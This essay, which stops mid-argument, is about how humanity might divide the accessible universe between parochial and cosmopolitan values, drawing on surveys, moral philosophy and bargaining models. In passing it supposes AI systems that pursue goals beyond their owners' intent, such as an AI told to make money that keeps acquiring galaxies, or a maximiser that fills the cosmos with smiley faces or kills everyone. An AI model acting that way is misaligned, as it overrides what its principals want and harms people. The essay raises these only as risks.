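Most American adults would save one person over 100 dogs, according to *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on moral concern in children and adults. Children aged five to nine tended to save two dogs or ten pigs over one person. The review also reports that adults still put humans first when researchers control for how intelligent an animal seems and how much it can suffer. This counts against Kagan's suggestion that most people favour persons rather than humans as such.

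Concern for digital minds is weaker still. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The median member of the public put the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2100 at 60%, and the median researcher put it at 70%. When participants considered a system they were confident had such experience, they supported protecting it about as much as they supported protecting businesses, and much less than animals or the environment. They were divided over whether to protect its welfare for its own sake.

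These opinions may not be stable. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites research in which people became more concerned about AI systems that seemed human-like, helpful or independent. If so, a company could make people care more about a digital mind by changing how it behaves, whether or not it felt anything. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could earn more money by harming an AI they did not think was sentient. On average, they chose the money in about 1.8 of three rounds, which is more than half but still shows some reluctance.

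Experts don't expect a consensus about digital minds. The 50 specialists surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median forecast that half of citizens would think digital minds should have basic protection from harm.

### What the surveys leave out

None of these surveys included a question about how to use a galaxy. Their results are a poor guide to how people would answer one, because most of the questions are about beings who already exist. The suffering-preventers and the expansionists disagree about what to do with empty galaxies, but both would split $1,000 equally between a neighbour and a stranger, so their answers would not reveal the disagreement.

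The surveys also don't show how people's priorities would change if they had far more to give. A father who gives his daughter $800 of his $1,000 in a money game might happily leave the rest of the universe to strangers once she had everything she could use. Another father might make the same choice but want a thousand galaxies for his descendants. A division of the cosmic endowment could easily satisfy the first father but not the second.

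Even a perfect survey would only record what people want now. The people who divide the future may have had centuries to reconsider, perhaps with the help of advisers much wiser than any human, so it matters whether reflection would lead them to want similar things.

### The expanding circle

Peter Singer's 1981 book *The Expanding Circle* offers a reason to think that reflection would unify people's concern. Singer starts from the view that human altruism evolved as a tendency to help relatives and people who might return the favour. But humans can also reason, and they have to justify their conduct to one another. A hunter who wants the best cut of meat won't persuade his companions by saying that it's for him. He has to give a reason that others could accept. Once he admits that his own interests count for no more than theirs, he will struggle to explain why the interests of people in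 the next valley should count for less. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it may take people further than they meant to go.

The abolition of slavery and the spread of equal rights for women fit this account, but other changes don't. Germany was one of the best-educated countries in the world when it stripped its Jewish citizens of their citizenship in 1935. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that we notice when the circle of moral concern expands but overlook the beings it no longer includes, such as the ancestors and gods to whom many societies believed they had duties. Most of these exclusions reflect a change in what people believe exists, so they may not show that people care less.

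Factory farming is a more troubling example, because it shows that people's concern can widen while their behaviour gets worse. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Many people today would say they care more about animals than their great-grandparents did, yet they pay for treatment their great-grandparents never saw.

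MacAskill and Moorhouse also question whether the mechanism behind past improvements would keep working. Slaves, workers and women won better treatment partly by arguing, striking and organising. Chickens can't do any of these things, possible future people can't argue for being created, and designers could make digital minds that never complain.

Recent trends are mixed too. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that the countries' values had moved further apart overall, especially on tolerance and self-expression, although neighbouring countries had become more alike.

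Children's moral development doesn't always follow Singer's pattern either. Marshall and her colleagues describe a study in which children from five countries heard about a child who was hurt or hungry and said whether a bystander had to help. Young children in every country thought that both parents and strangers had to help. By about age ten, American and German children thought only parents did. Older children in India and Japan generally still thought strangers had to help too, and in Uganda older children were more likely than younger ones to say that friends and strangers must help.

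Marshall and her colleagues suggest that younger children may not yet understand what people give up when they help others. If that is why older children take a narrower view, understanding the facts better can narrow people's concern as well as widen it. But these studies asked children about duties, not about what they themselves would give up. Other researchers have found that children become more willing to give stickers to strangers as they get older.

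### Whether evolution discredits partiality

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer have a further reason to expect careful thinkers to become impartial. They argue that evolution gives us grounds to distrust partiality but not impartiality. They are responding to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought it rational to pursue your own good and also rational to pursue everyone's, and could not say which should win. Their argument has four steps:

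1. A moral intuition is less trustworthy if we can explain why people have it without assuming that it is true.
2. Natural selection explains why people favour themselves and their relatives. Those who did so left more descendants, whether or not they were justified.
3. Natural selection does not explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as your own, since acting on that belief would usually have left you with fewer descendants.
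4. The best explanation of that belief is that people reached it by reasoning.

The ability to reason also evolved, but that doesn't necessarily make its conclusions unreliable. Our ancestors presumably benefited from being able to count, and the same ability lets mathematicians prove theorems that never helped anyone survive.

Guy Kahane replies in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that the argument defeats itself. Impartiality requires giving everyone's good equal weight, but it doesn't specify what is good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer believe that suffering is bad, and natural selection explains that belief at least as well as it explains love of kin, because animals that didn't mind being burned left few descendants. An evolutionary explanation that discredits partiality would therefore also discredit the belief that suffering is bad, and if we can defend that belief despite its origins,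 we may be able to defend partiality in the same way.

They could answer that anyone in pain can tell directly that the pain is bad, whereas nobody can tell directly that her own child matters more than other children. The difference is real, but relying on it makes their case depend on a claim about pain that has little to do with evolution.

The third step is also open to doubt. Toddlers readily help strangers, and Marshall and her colleagues think it plausible that young children have an innate concern for strangers and animals. Economists can also explain universalism without assuming it is true. Enke describes a theory that morality evolved to support cooperation, so people who mostly work with relatives become loyal to them, while people who deal with strangers learn to treat strangers fairly. Consistent with this, Cappelen and his colleagues found less universalism in countries with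 tighter kinship networks and a history of irrigation, which requires close cooperation among neighbours. If people come to treat strangers fairly because doing so benefits them, impartiality is as open to debunking as partiality.

Even if the argument succeeded, it might not change what people want. A mother who learns why natural selection favoured maternal love has no obvious reason to love her daughter less. The argument is most threatening to people who think their own group really is more important than others, because that is a belief about the world and could be false.

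### If there are moral facts

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and be motivated to bring it about. They think this is unlikely whether or not there are moral facts.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, careful thinkers everywhere might discover the same truths, much as mathematicians do. But because these truths would not depend on what people think, they might conflict with what people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the correct view would strike most people as very weird or even alien, and that many would not want to act on it.

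The seriousness of this problem depends on how moral beliefs affect motivation. Internalists think that sincerely believing an act is wrong always gives you some motivation not to do it. If so, people may avoid learning inconvenient truths, as someone might avoid a lecture on how much he ought to give to charity. Externalists think you can believe an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If they are right, everyone might accept the truth and behave as before.

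The argument is less convincing if the moral truth is close to what people already believe. For example, if moderate cosmopolitans are right that people may favour their friends, most people would hardly have to change. But they would not all want the same future. People with agent-relative reasons could agree about every moral fact and still need to bargain, like the two mothers competing for a lifeboat seat.

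### If there are no moral facts

Antirealists deny that moral facts of this kind exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on subjectivism, which in its simplest form holds that one outcome is better than another, for you, if you prefer it. On this view, morality is unlikely to seem alien, but nothing draws different people towards the same conclusion.

A more sophisticated subjectivist says that what matters is what you would prefer after ideal reflection, with your factual mistakes and inconsistencies removed. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would make people's preferences converge. Suppose two people conclude that only pleasure matters. They still have to decide which possible experiences are best, including many that no human has ever had, and which kinds of mind should have them. If antirealism is true, no independent facts about value settle these questions, so small differences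 in taste could lead them to want very different universes.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use an analogy to argue that present moral agreement is weak evidence that people would agree after much more reflection. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together whichever way they go, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People today have done very little moral reflection, and they agree on things such as health that are useful for almost any purpose. They may disagree more once technology has given everyone good health and they have to decide what to do with it.

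In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that you should be guided by what an idealised version of yourself would want, but he finds no neutral way to choose the version. You could imagine yourself with more knowledge, more intelligence or a thousand more years of experience, and these selves might disagree. Some might want things that would horrify you now. Carlsmith concludes that people can't discover their true values just by consulting an ideal self, and at some point have to decide for themselves what to stand for.

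Suppose one of the traditionalists wants to know what he would value on reflection. One version of him spends a thousand years studying philosophy and comes to regard his village as one place among billions. Another spends a thousand years farming there and grows more attached to it. Both have learned a great deal, and he can't decide which to trust without relying on the values he has now.

### The case for optimism

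Optimists can point out that many moral disagreements are about facts. People who disagree about whether to legalise euthanasia may disagree only about what would happen if it became legal. Other people hold conflicting principles without having noticed the conflict. Advanced AI could help with both problems, and it might also do philosophy better than people can. Nick Bostrom, quoted by MacAskill and Moorhouse, suggests that the best human philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it.

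The value of good experiences, such as bliss, may also be obvious to any mind that has them, in which case humans, aliens and AI systems could all discover it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence this broad is more likely than convergence among humans alone, because human nature seems too vague to lead people to the same precise conclusions. Something outside human nature would have to lead people to agree, and it could lead other minds to the same view.

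Impartial values might also spread without anyone changing their mind. People who care about future generations may save more and have more children, so people with their values could come to control a growing share of the world's wealth. But people can also be patient for bad reasons, and a dynasty that wants to glorify its founder far into the future has just as much reason to save.

The main obstacle to convergence is that people may not want their values corrected. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and to ask for help achieving the goals they already have rather than whether to change them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to treat AI advisers the same way. They imagine someone buying a birthday present for his partner who suspects that, after countless years of reflection, he could no longer justify putting his partner first. Most people in that position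 would probably still buy the present.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, however, think that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, so people would have to agree very precisely to reach one of them. Much less agreement could still make the future easier to divide. The traditionalists and the expansionists don't need the same ideals to agree that the traditionalists may keep Earth. If reflection convinced the traditionalists that their animals suffer, and they changed how they farm, the suffering-preventers would lose one of their main objections to that arrangement. The suffering-preventers would still disagree with the expansionists about whether to fill the empty galaxies, because that dispute doesn't depend on a factual mistake by either side.

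## Dividing resources when the two sides want different things

Whether dividing resources can nearly satisfy both the traditionalists and the expansionists depends on how much each side gains from having more and whether they want the same things.

### Satiable, linear and location-bound values

Let *s*, from 0 to 1, be the share of all resources that a group controls, and let *v* be how fully the group achieves its ideal.

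Linear values follow *v* = *s*, so doubling the resources always doubles the value. The expansionists' values are roughly linear, because a second galaxy can hold about as many happy lives as the first.

Values are satiable if a limited amount of resources can almost fully satisfy them. A simple formula for a group's satisfaction is *v* = *s*/(*s* + *k*), where *s* is the group's share of resources and *k* is the share at which it is half satisfied. When its share is nine times *k*, the group is 90% satisfied, and more resources add little after that.

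Location-bound values depend on which resources a group has. If *e* is the fraction of Earth that the traditionalists keep, their formula might be *v* = *e*, however many other planets they own. The 2025 essay *Stratified Utopia* cites Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges as places for which believers would accept no substitute.

Parochial values are often satiable or tied to a particular place, and cosmopolitan values are often linear in resources, but there are exceptions. A cosmopolitan who only wants everyone to be above some minimum level of welfare may need few resources, while a dynasty that wants its founder's statue on every planet will never have enough.

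Suppose the parochial side gets a share *s* of the resources, parochial value is *s*/(*s* + *k*) with *k* = 0.00001, and cosmopolitan value is 1 − *s*.

| Parochial share | Parochial side achieves | Cosmopolitan side achieves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 50% | 99.999% |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 50% |

Both sides get at least 90% at any share between about 0.0001 and 0.1. The upper end of that range is about a thousand times the lower end, so either side could bargain quite badly and still have a near-best future.

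If *k* were much above 0.01, no division could give both sides 90%. But even 0.00001 is generous to the parochial side, because it means the group needs 200,000 of the 20 billion galaxies to be even half satisfied. The traditionalists want only one planet and its sun, so their *k* would be far smaller.

### A split of 99.99 to 0.01

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for a world that humans share with digital super-beneficiaries. Policy A gives everything to humans, and policy B gives everything to the super-beneficiaries. Policy C gives the super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

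Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would consider C about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human perspective, C may be at least 90% as good as A. Their reason is that advanced technology would make even 0.01% of the resources worth vastly more than everything humanity owns today. They therefore think both sides should want A and B to be less likely and C more likely.

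We can define these percentages by gambles, as *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) does. A future is worth 91% of the best one if you would be indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 91% chance of the best one and a 9% chance of nothing. If C is worth 91% to the human side, that side should reject C only if it has more than a 91% chance of winning everything. The other side would need a chance above 99.99%. Both can't have odds that good, so if both reject C, at least one is overconfident.

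Bostrom proposed a similar split in 2014. He imagined a superintelligent AI that could turn the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, but doing so would kill everyone. He preferred to set aside the Milky Way for humans and animals, and thought this was consistent with giving morality great weight.

Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant. Keeping the preserve might mean that 10²⁴ beings thrive there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares Bostrom's appeal to fractions to excusing a murder on the grounds that seven billion other people are still alive. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubts that someone who gave morality great weight could choose it.

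He is right that a small fraction can be an enormous loss. To someone with linear values, a galaxy is worth as much when it is one of 20 billion as when it is the only one. The 99.99% figure therefore gives the expansionists a reason to accept a deal only if they might lose by refusing it.

### Preserving a galaxy or a planet

In Forethought's version of the split, the Milky Way goes to people with common-sense values and the rest of the universe to people who want the greatest total well-being. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one possible common-sense utopia, in which about a hundred billion people would be alive at any time, free to live almost as they liked, with very little suffering among animals or digital minds. It would fit within the Solar System, so the Milky Way would have far more room than it needs.

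The arrangement might be possible even if one group were a small minority. Most people may have so little use for distant galaxies that a few enthusiasts could get them by giving up little in return. Groups could also want different kinds of resources. Some might want rocky planets at a comfortable temperature, while others might want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. People who want to benefit those alive today might accept fewer resources in return for getting them sooner.

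In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and rearranging the rest of the accessible universe to produce as much moral value as possible. They leave open where the boundary should be and which values should guide the work beyond it. They argue that people on Earth would give up little, since humanity has done almost nothing outside the Solar System except send out five probes.

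A preserve would also insure against mistakes. An AI told to maximise happiness might misunderstand and fill the cosmos with smiley faces, which could be worth nothing. Life on Earth would still have its value, provided the mistake didn't also destroy the boundary protecting it.

Baum and Owe admit that their plan wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks Earth should be optimised too, or someone who wants the whole cosmos left in its natural state. They also note that the expansionists could face the traditionalists' problem themselves. If the expansionists discovered a much better way to rearrange stars after they had finished the nearest ones, they would have to decide whether to replace the beings they had already created. Baum and Owe suggest leaving those beings alone, drawing a second boundary around them, and using the improved methods only beyond it.

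### Near and distant resources

*Stratified Utopia* starts from a conflict within its author, who wants to go to parties at the weekend, raise children and be admired by friends, but also wants the universe to contain as much well-being as possible. A universe devoted entirely to well-being would have no room for the parties, but the parties need only a little space near Earth, and the rest could be devoted to well-being.

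The essay calls the two sets of values "mundane" and "exotic". People's mundane values are satiable, mostly concern the near future and require physical things. Their exotic values are linear, give equal weight to all times and can be met by computer simulations. This division is close to the one between parochial and cosmopolitan values but not identical, since wanting to be admired is mundane but isn't a loyalty to anyone.

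The proposal is to arrange the universe in layers around Earth. In the innermost layer, people still drive to school and go to work, but there is no extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies or live in virtual worlds. The outermost layers might contain minds in constant bliss, or matter arranged for purposes nobody today could understand. The expansionists would have to wait billions of years for some of their galaxies, but the delay matters little to people who give all times equal weight.

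Another option is to divide the resources by time, giving mundane values the first million years and exotic values everything after that. The essay rejects this plan because every sacred site would eventually be handed over, and the traditionalists would object for the same reason. A monk who hopes that someone will always sing the evening prayers wouldn't be satisfied with a guarantee that expires after a million years.

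The "firewalls" that the essay proposes between layers would probably trouble the traditionalists too. They would stop information from the outer layers reaching the inner ones, because ordinary concerns might seem trivial to people who knew about the outer layers. People in the inner layers would then have worse lives in most respects without knowing that they could leave. To make up for this, the essay suggests moving people outwards when they die, if they would agree to it on reflection. But many of the traditionalists would presumably want to know the truth and stay on Earth anyway.

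The essay argues that several different processes could produce this result. In a market, the traditionalists would sell their claims to distant galaxies for guarantees about Earth. In a war, each side would fight hardest for what it valued most. A dictator who held both sets of values might divide the universe the same way. War is the least convincing of these, because a victorious army would have little reason to stop at the edge of the Solar System. One commenter on the essay expected the winner to take everything.

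### Why bargaining leads to specialisation

The Nash bargaining solution is a standard prediction of what reasonable bargainers would agree on. It picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal (the disagreement point). *Stratified Utopia* applies it to an example in which *x* is the fraction of near resources that goes to the exotic side and *y* is the fraction of distant resources that does.

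Mundane value = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

Exotic value = *x* + 100*y*

Each side values one kind of resource 100 times as much as the other kind. Without a deal, each side gets half of each kind and scores 50.5.

| Division | Mundane value | Exotic value | Product of gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deal (*x* = 0.5, *y* = 0.5) | 50.5 | 50.5 | 0 |
| Mundane side also keeps a quarter of the distant resources (*x* = 0, *y* = 0.75) | 100.25 | 75 | about 1,219 |
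| Full specialisation (*x* = 0, *y* = 1) | 100 | 100 | about 2,450 |
| Each side gets what it values least (*x* = 1, *y* = 0) | 1 | 1 | none, since both lose |

Full specialisation gives the largest possible product of the two sides' gains. The two values add up to 101 − 99*x* + 99*y*, which is highest, at 200, when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. The total without a deal is 101, so the combined gains cannot exceed 99. Two gains that add up to 99 have the largest product when they are equal, at 49.5 each, and full specialisation gives each side that amount. A rival rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have gained, and it leads to the same division.

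This result doesn't depend on the sides being equally strong. Suppose the mundane side would get only a tenth of each kind of resource if the talks failed. The Nash solution would still give it everything near Earth, because the exotic side has little use for those resources and a lot to gain from the mundane side's tenth of the distant ones. The mundane side would give up some of the near resources only if its share without a deal were below about 2%. At 1% it would keep roughly half of them. At zero there would be no deal, since the exotic side would already have everything.

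### When both sides want the same resources

The deal in that example works because the two sides value different resources. It doesn't require anyone's values to be satiable, since both formulas are linear. If each side valued its favourite kind of resource *w* times as much as the other kind, then getting all of its favourite and none of the other would give it *w*/(*w* + 1) of the value it would get from owning everything. That is 99% when *w* is 100, 91% when *w* is 10 and only 67% when *w* is 2.

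When *w* is 1, the two sides value everything alike, and their scores always add up to 2, so one side can gain only what the other loses. No division is better for both sides than an even split, and neither can reach 90% unless the other falls to 10%.

Two groups of expansionists could easily be in this position. One might want to fill the universe with simple bliss, and the other with lives of learning and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, whatever is valuable, the best uses of resources probably produce far more of it than almost any other use. If so, each group would regard the other's galaxies as mostly wasted. They could divide the sky like a pie, one of the variants Baum and Owe describe, but each would lose whatever the other received. They would do better only if they found a use of galaxies that both valued highly.

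People with similar values may therefore have less to offer each other than people with very different ones. Forethought's essay illustrates this with Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably make a better deal with Claudia than with Bob.

Location-bound values can conflict in the same way on a much smaller scale. In the discussion below *Stratified Utopia*, its author mentions people who would mourn if the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem were never rebuilt, and others who would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Extra planets would not resolve this conflict, because both groups care about the same site.

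Some cosmopolitans think that value has an upper limit. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, then humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total. Over such a small part, even a curve that eventually flattens out is almost straight, so people who believe in this kind of limit would bargain as if their values were linear.

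Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, offers a different kind of limit. It compares the possible kinds of good experience to colours on a wheel, and suggests that a future is better if it includes more of them. Each near-copy of an experience adds less value than the one before. On this view, a universe filled with copies of one blissful mind would miss most kinds of good experience. People who hold it might even be glad to have the traditionalists on Earth, since few others would live that way. But they could still want most of the galaxies, because the range of possible experiences may be immense, and value grows almost linearly until similar experiences become very numerous.

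### Whether parochial values stay satiable

The case for a generous division depends on the traditionalists not wanting much more than they have. *Stratified Utopia* tests this by introspection. The part of its author that likes parties would not become any happier on learning that the universe was ten times larger. The essay admits that this test may be unreliable, because people think about the universe in the abstract and might feel differently if someone offered them a particular galaxy.

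Self-interested wishes can also be linear in resources, and people with such wishes would not be satisfied with the Milky Way alone. Forethought's essay mentions people who might collect galaxies for their own sake, or who might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000.

A more common wish may be to live longer. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 post, responds to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario's epilogue, people's wealth before advanced AI largely determines who permanently owns the galaxies. According to the post, a bigger mansion soon stops making much difference, but a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so their owner could live roughly a thousand times as long.

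This is a serious problem for the idea that rich people eventually have enough, though it affects some people more than others. Traditionalists who want to grow old and lie in their ancestors' burial ground would have no use for a trillion years of life. Others might want the trillion years but care much less about the last million than about the first.

To prevent permanent inequality, the post suggests giving everyone a share of space that they can never sell. This would protect people from selling too cheaply, but also stop the traditionalists from trading their galaxies for guarantees about Earth. The post argues that nearly everyone would still find some use for their share, such as mining it and sending the output home.

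People who want to outrank their rivals may be insatiable too, since each new galaxy that one of them acquires gives the others a reason to get another. *Stratified Utopia* gives two replies. The first is that people show off with expensive things, whatever their mass, and a distant galaxy might be cheap. The second is that a race for galaxies would use up a lot of every rival's resources without changing their ranking much, so they would have good reason to agree to stop. But the first reply creates a difficulty for the traditionalists, because people who care about rank would want to buy land near Earth if it is scarce and expensive.

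Satiable people might also use insatiable agents. Someone who tells an AI to make as much money as possible may only want a comfortable life, but the AI could keep acquiring galaxies long after its owner stopped caring.

Finally, people's values may change. After long conversations with a superintelligent AI, they might come to see "here" and "now" as nothing special, or start to care about digital minds as much as their neighbours. The economist Robin Hanson expects competition to favour people and organisations that plan far ahead, who could eventually displace those who don't. *Stratified Utopia* answers that the division might happen before any of this, and that people who want to protect their families may refuse reflection that would weaken that wish. But if reflection would make the traditionalists want more, leaving them with only Earth would satisfy their current values but not the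 ones they would develop.

### Whether great wealth makes people generous

Some optimists think that the division will take care of itself, because people who have everything they want for themselves will spend the rest on others. Forethought's essay represents such a person with the formula

*U*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *y*

where *x* is spending on oneself, *y* is spending on altruistic causes, and *f* rises more and more slowly. Suppose that *f*(*x*) is 10 times the natural logarithm of *x*. This person spends the first 10 units of wealth on herself, because until then another unit for herself is worth more to her than a unit for others. After that, every unit goes to others. With 100 units she gives away 90%, and with a million she gives away 99.999%. Even a weak preference for doing good would eventually direct almost all her resources.

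The evidence from today's billionaires is not encouraging. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. Their figure is based on an estimate that people with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they gave $40 billion to $50 billion if they gave the same share of their wealth as the others did.

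The 6% figure may understate billionaires' generosity, because they reinvest most of their income. Their giving might be 20% to 50% of what they spend. Some may also plan to give their fortunes away later. But if great wealth reliably made people altruistic, we should already see more giving. The formula would also fit someone who wanted to collect galaxies, with *y* as the size of the collection.

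How much this generosity matters depends on what its recipients want. *Open Thread 415*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that after enormous economic growth, redistributing between 0.0001% and 1% of all wealth would keep people as well off as they are now. Americans already give about 2% of their income to charity, and their governments redistribute about 25%. Similar rates in the future could easily support people with modest needs. But if the rich owned nearly all the galaxies and gave away 6% of them, cosmopolitans with linear values would still lack most of what they wanted.

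Great wealth could also make a bargain harder to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many people today might be nearly satisfied by a deal that gave them the ordinary goods they lack. Once they were very rich and had those goods, any further wishes might be linear in resources and require far more resources to satisfy. The same people might therefore accept a modest share now but refuse it later.

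### An estimate of 5%

*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of something like its layered universe at about 5%. The estimate is the product of four probabilities:

- 75% that resources go to whoever values them most.
- 50% that people with mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division is made.
- 45% that they still want different resources at that point.
- 30% that the division lasts.

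The second premise could fail if one side became dominant, or if people built an AI with a goal like making paperclips. Aliens could also limit how much there is to divide. The essay cites a model by Hanson and his colleagues in which humanity would get between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 100,000 would leave plenty for the expansionists after the traditionalists took the Milky Way, but it would leave less to offer any parochial group with larger ambitions.

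The division is least likely to last if the expansionists later find a use for Earth and can easily take it. Even if defenders have the advantage and an AI enforces the contract, nobody knows whether an agreement made this early could bind people millions of years later.

Multiplying the four figures gives the right answer only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. Raising every figure by ten percentage points would more than double the result, to about 11%, and lowering every figure by ten points would cut it to about 2%. The author calls the multiplication naive, and later gave a range of 5% to 10% in reply to a critic. The critic had complained that the author started the essay with an attractive future and then looked for reasons to expect it, and the author accepted this as fair.

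The estimate rises to about 17% if the division doesn't have to last. That figure still covers only this arrangement, and the traditionalists could also keep Earth in a future where the other galaxies went to people with quite different values, or to nobody.

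## When one side cares about what happens everywhere

The suffering-preventers want the traditionalists to stop hurting animals. That is an external preference, one about what other people do or get. A personal preference is about what you do or get yourself. BLTC Research's *Preference* traces the distinction to Ronald Dworkin's 1977 book *Taking Rights Seriously*. Dividing territory works well for personal preferences, because each group can satisfy them on its own side of the border, but it doesn't help people who care about what happens on the other side.

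### How 1% of the resources can cancel the other 99%

Suppose the parochial side holds 1% of all resources and spends a tenth of that on a practice that causes suffering. The cosmopolitan side uses the other 99% for good lives. It thinks resources spent on the practice do 1,000 times as much harm as the same resources could do good. Its total is

0.99 − (0.001 × 1,000) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

The cosmopolitan side controls almost everything but would still prefer an empty universe. Even if the parochial side did as much good as possible with the rest of its share, that would add only 0.009, and the total would stay below zero.

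These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the weight given to suffering.

| Weight on suffering | Cosmopolitan total |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | −0.01 |
| 10,000 | −9.01 |

Someone could reach a high weight without thinking that suffering matters more than happiness, because the same resources might support far more miserable beings in cages than comfortable ones.

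More territory would barely help the cosmopolitan side. If the parochial side handed over everything except the resources it uses for the practice, the total would only rise to −0.001. If the parochial side kept its whole share but dropped the practice, the total would be at least 0.99. The cosmopolitan side would even prefer owning half of a universe without the practice to owning almost all of a universe with it.

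The loss is smaller if the practice shrinks along with the territory. If the parochial side held only 0.1% and still spent a tenth of it on the practice, the total would be 0.899. If the traditionalists had only Earth and the Sun, the loss would be too small to notice. But this reassures only cosmopolitans who think happiness in one place can make up for suffering in another. Some suffering-preventers think nothing can make up for extreme suffering, and they would object just as strongly if the universe were a billion times larger.

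### When parochial values reach outward

Parochial values can include external preferences too. Suppose the traditionalists' faith teaches that only God may create minds. They ask for nothing beyond Earth, but they regard every galaxy of digital minds as sacrilege, so they could have everything they want at home and still think the future had gone terribly wrong. Or suppose a clan wants its emigrants' grandchildren to marry within the faith. It would then care who they marry on every planet where they settle. A tiny share of resources can nearly satisfy parochial values only if the group's wishes are about its own life.

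Two groups that claim the same sacred site have a different problem, since neither would accept a substitute. Whether they can share the site depends on what each group wants. If both only want to pray there, they can divide the building or take turns. Jews and Muslims do both at the Cave of the Patriarchs in Hebron, where each community has its own section and gets the whole building for ten days a year. The arrangement followed a massacre there in 1994 and soldiers guard it, so it hardly shows that the two communities are content.

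Sharing a holy site fails if each group believes the other's worship defiles it. The groups could draw lots, but an even chance of getting the whole site is worth only half as much to each group as a guarantee. Postponement sometimes works better. Many Orthodox Jews believe the Temple in Jerusalem should be rebuilt only when the Messiah comes, so they can hope for it without threatening the mosque that stands there now.

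### Sen's liberal paradox

Liberals respond to most external preferences by letting people decide their own affairs, whatever others think. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that this policy can lead to a result that everyone likes less than another available one.

His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. One of them can read it, or neither can. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even more pleased if Prude had to.

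1. Lewd may decide whether he reads the book or nobody does. He would rather read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
2. Prude may decide whether he reads the book or nobody does. He would rather not read it, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
3. It follows that "Lewd reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
4. But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads".

Each of the three outcomes therefore loses to one of the others. Sen's general result is that no rule for making choices on behalf of a society can work for every possible set of preferences while also following every preference that everyone shares and giving at least two people the final say over at least one matter each.

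The same thing could happen between planets. Suppose people on one planet hunt whales and people on another keep hens in cages, and each group minds the other's practice more than it values its own. If each planet governs itself, both practices continue, even though both groups would rather end both.

Several of Sen's critics, including the philosopher Allan Gibbard, replied that a right includes the power to give it up. Prude can sign a contract promising to read the book if Lewd doesn't, and the two planets can sign a treaty. Nobody's rights are violated, and both sides get what they prefer. This is a good answer when somebody can enforce the deal, but Prude might only pretend to read, and checking on him would take a lot of snooping. The deal is also designed to benefit only those who sign it. The whales and hens happen to benefit from this treaty, but two planets that enjoyed each other's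 cruelty could just as freely agree to more of it.

Sen suggested that liberty may depend on people learning to respect each other's personal choices. That is sensible advice about choices such as which novels to read, but people who want to prevent suffering would say that slaughtering an animal is not a personal choice, because it harms the animal.

### Dworkin's proposal to ignore external preferences

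The paradox arises only because Lewd and Prude each care about what the other reads. Dworkin thinks governments should leave such preferences out of their calculations. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), he argues that even utilitarians should agree if they think governments should satisfy as many preferences as possible while counting everyone's equally.

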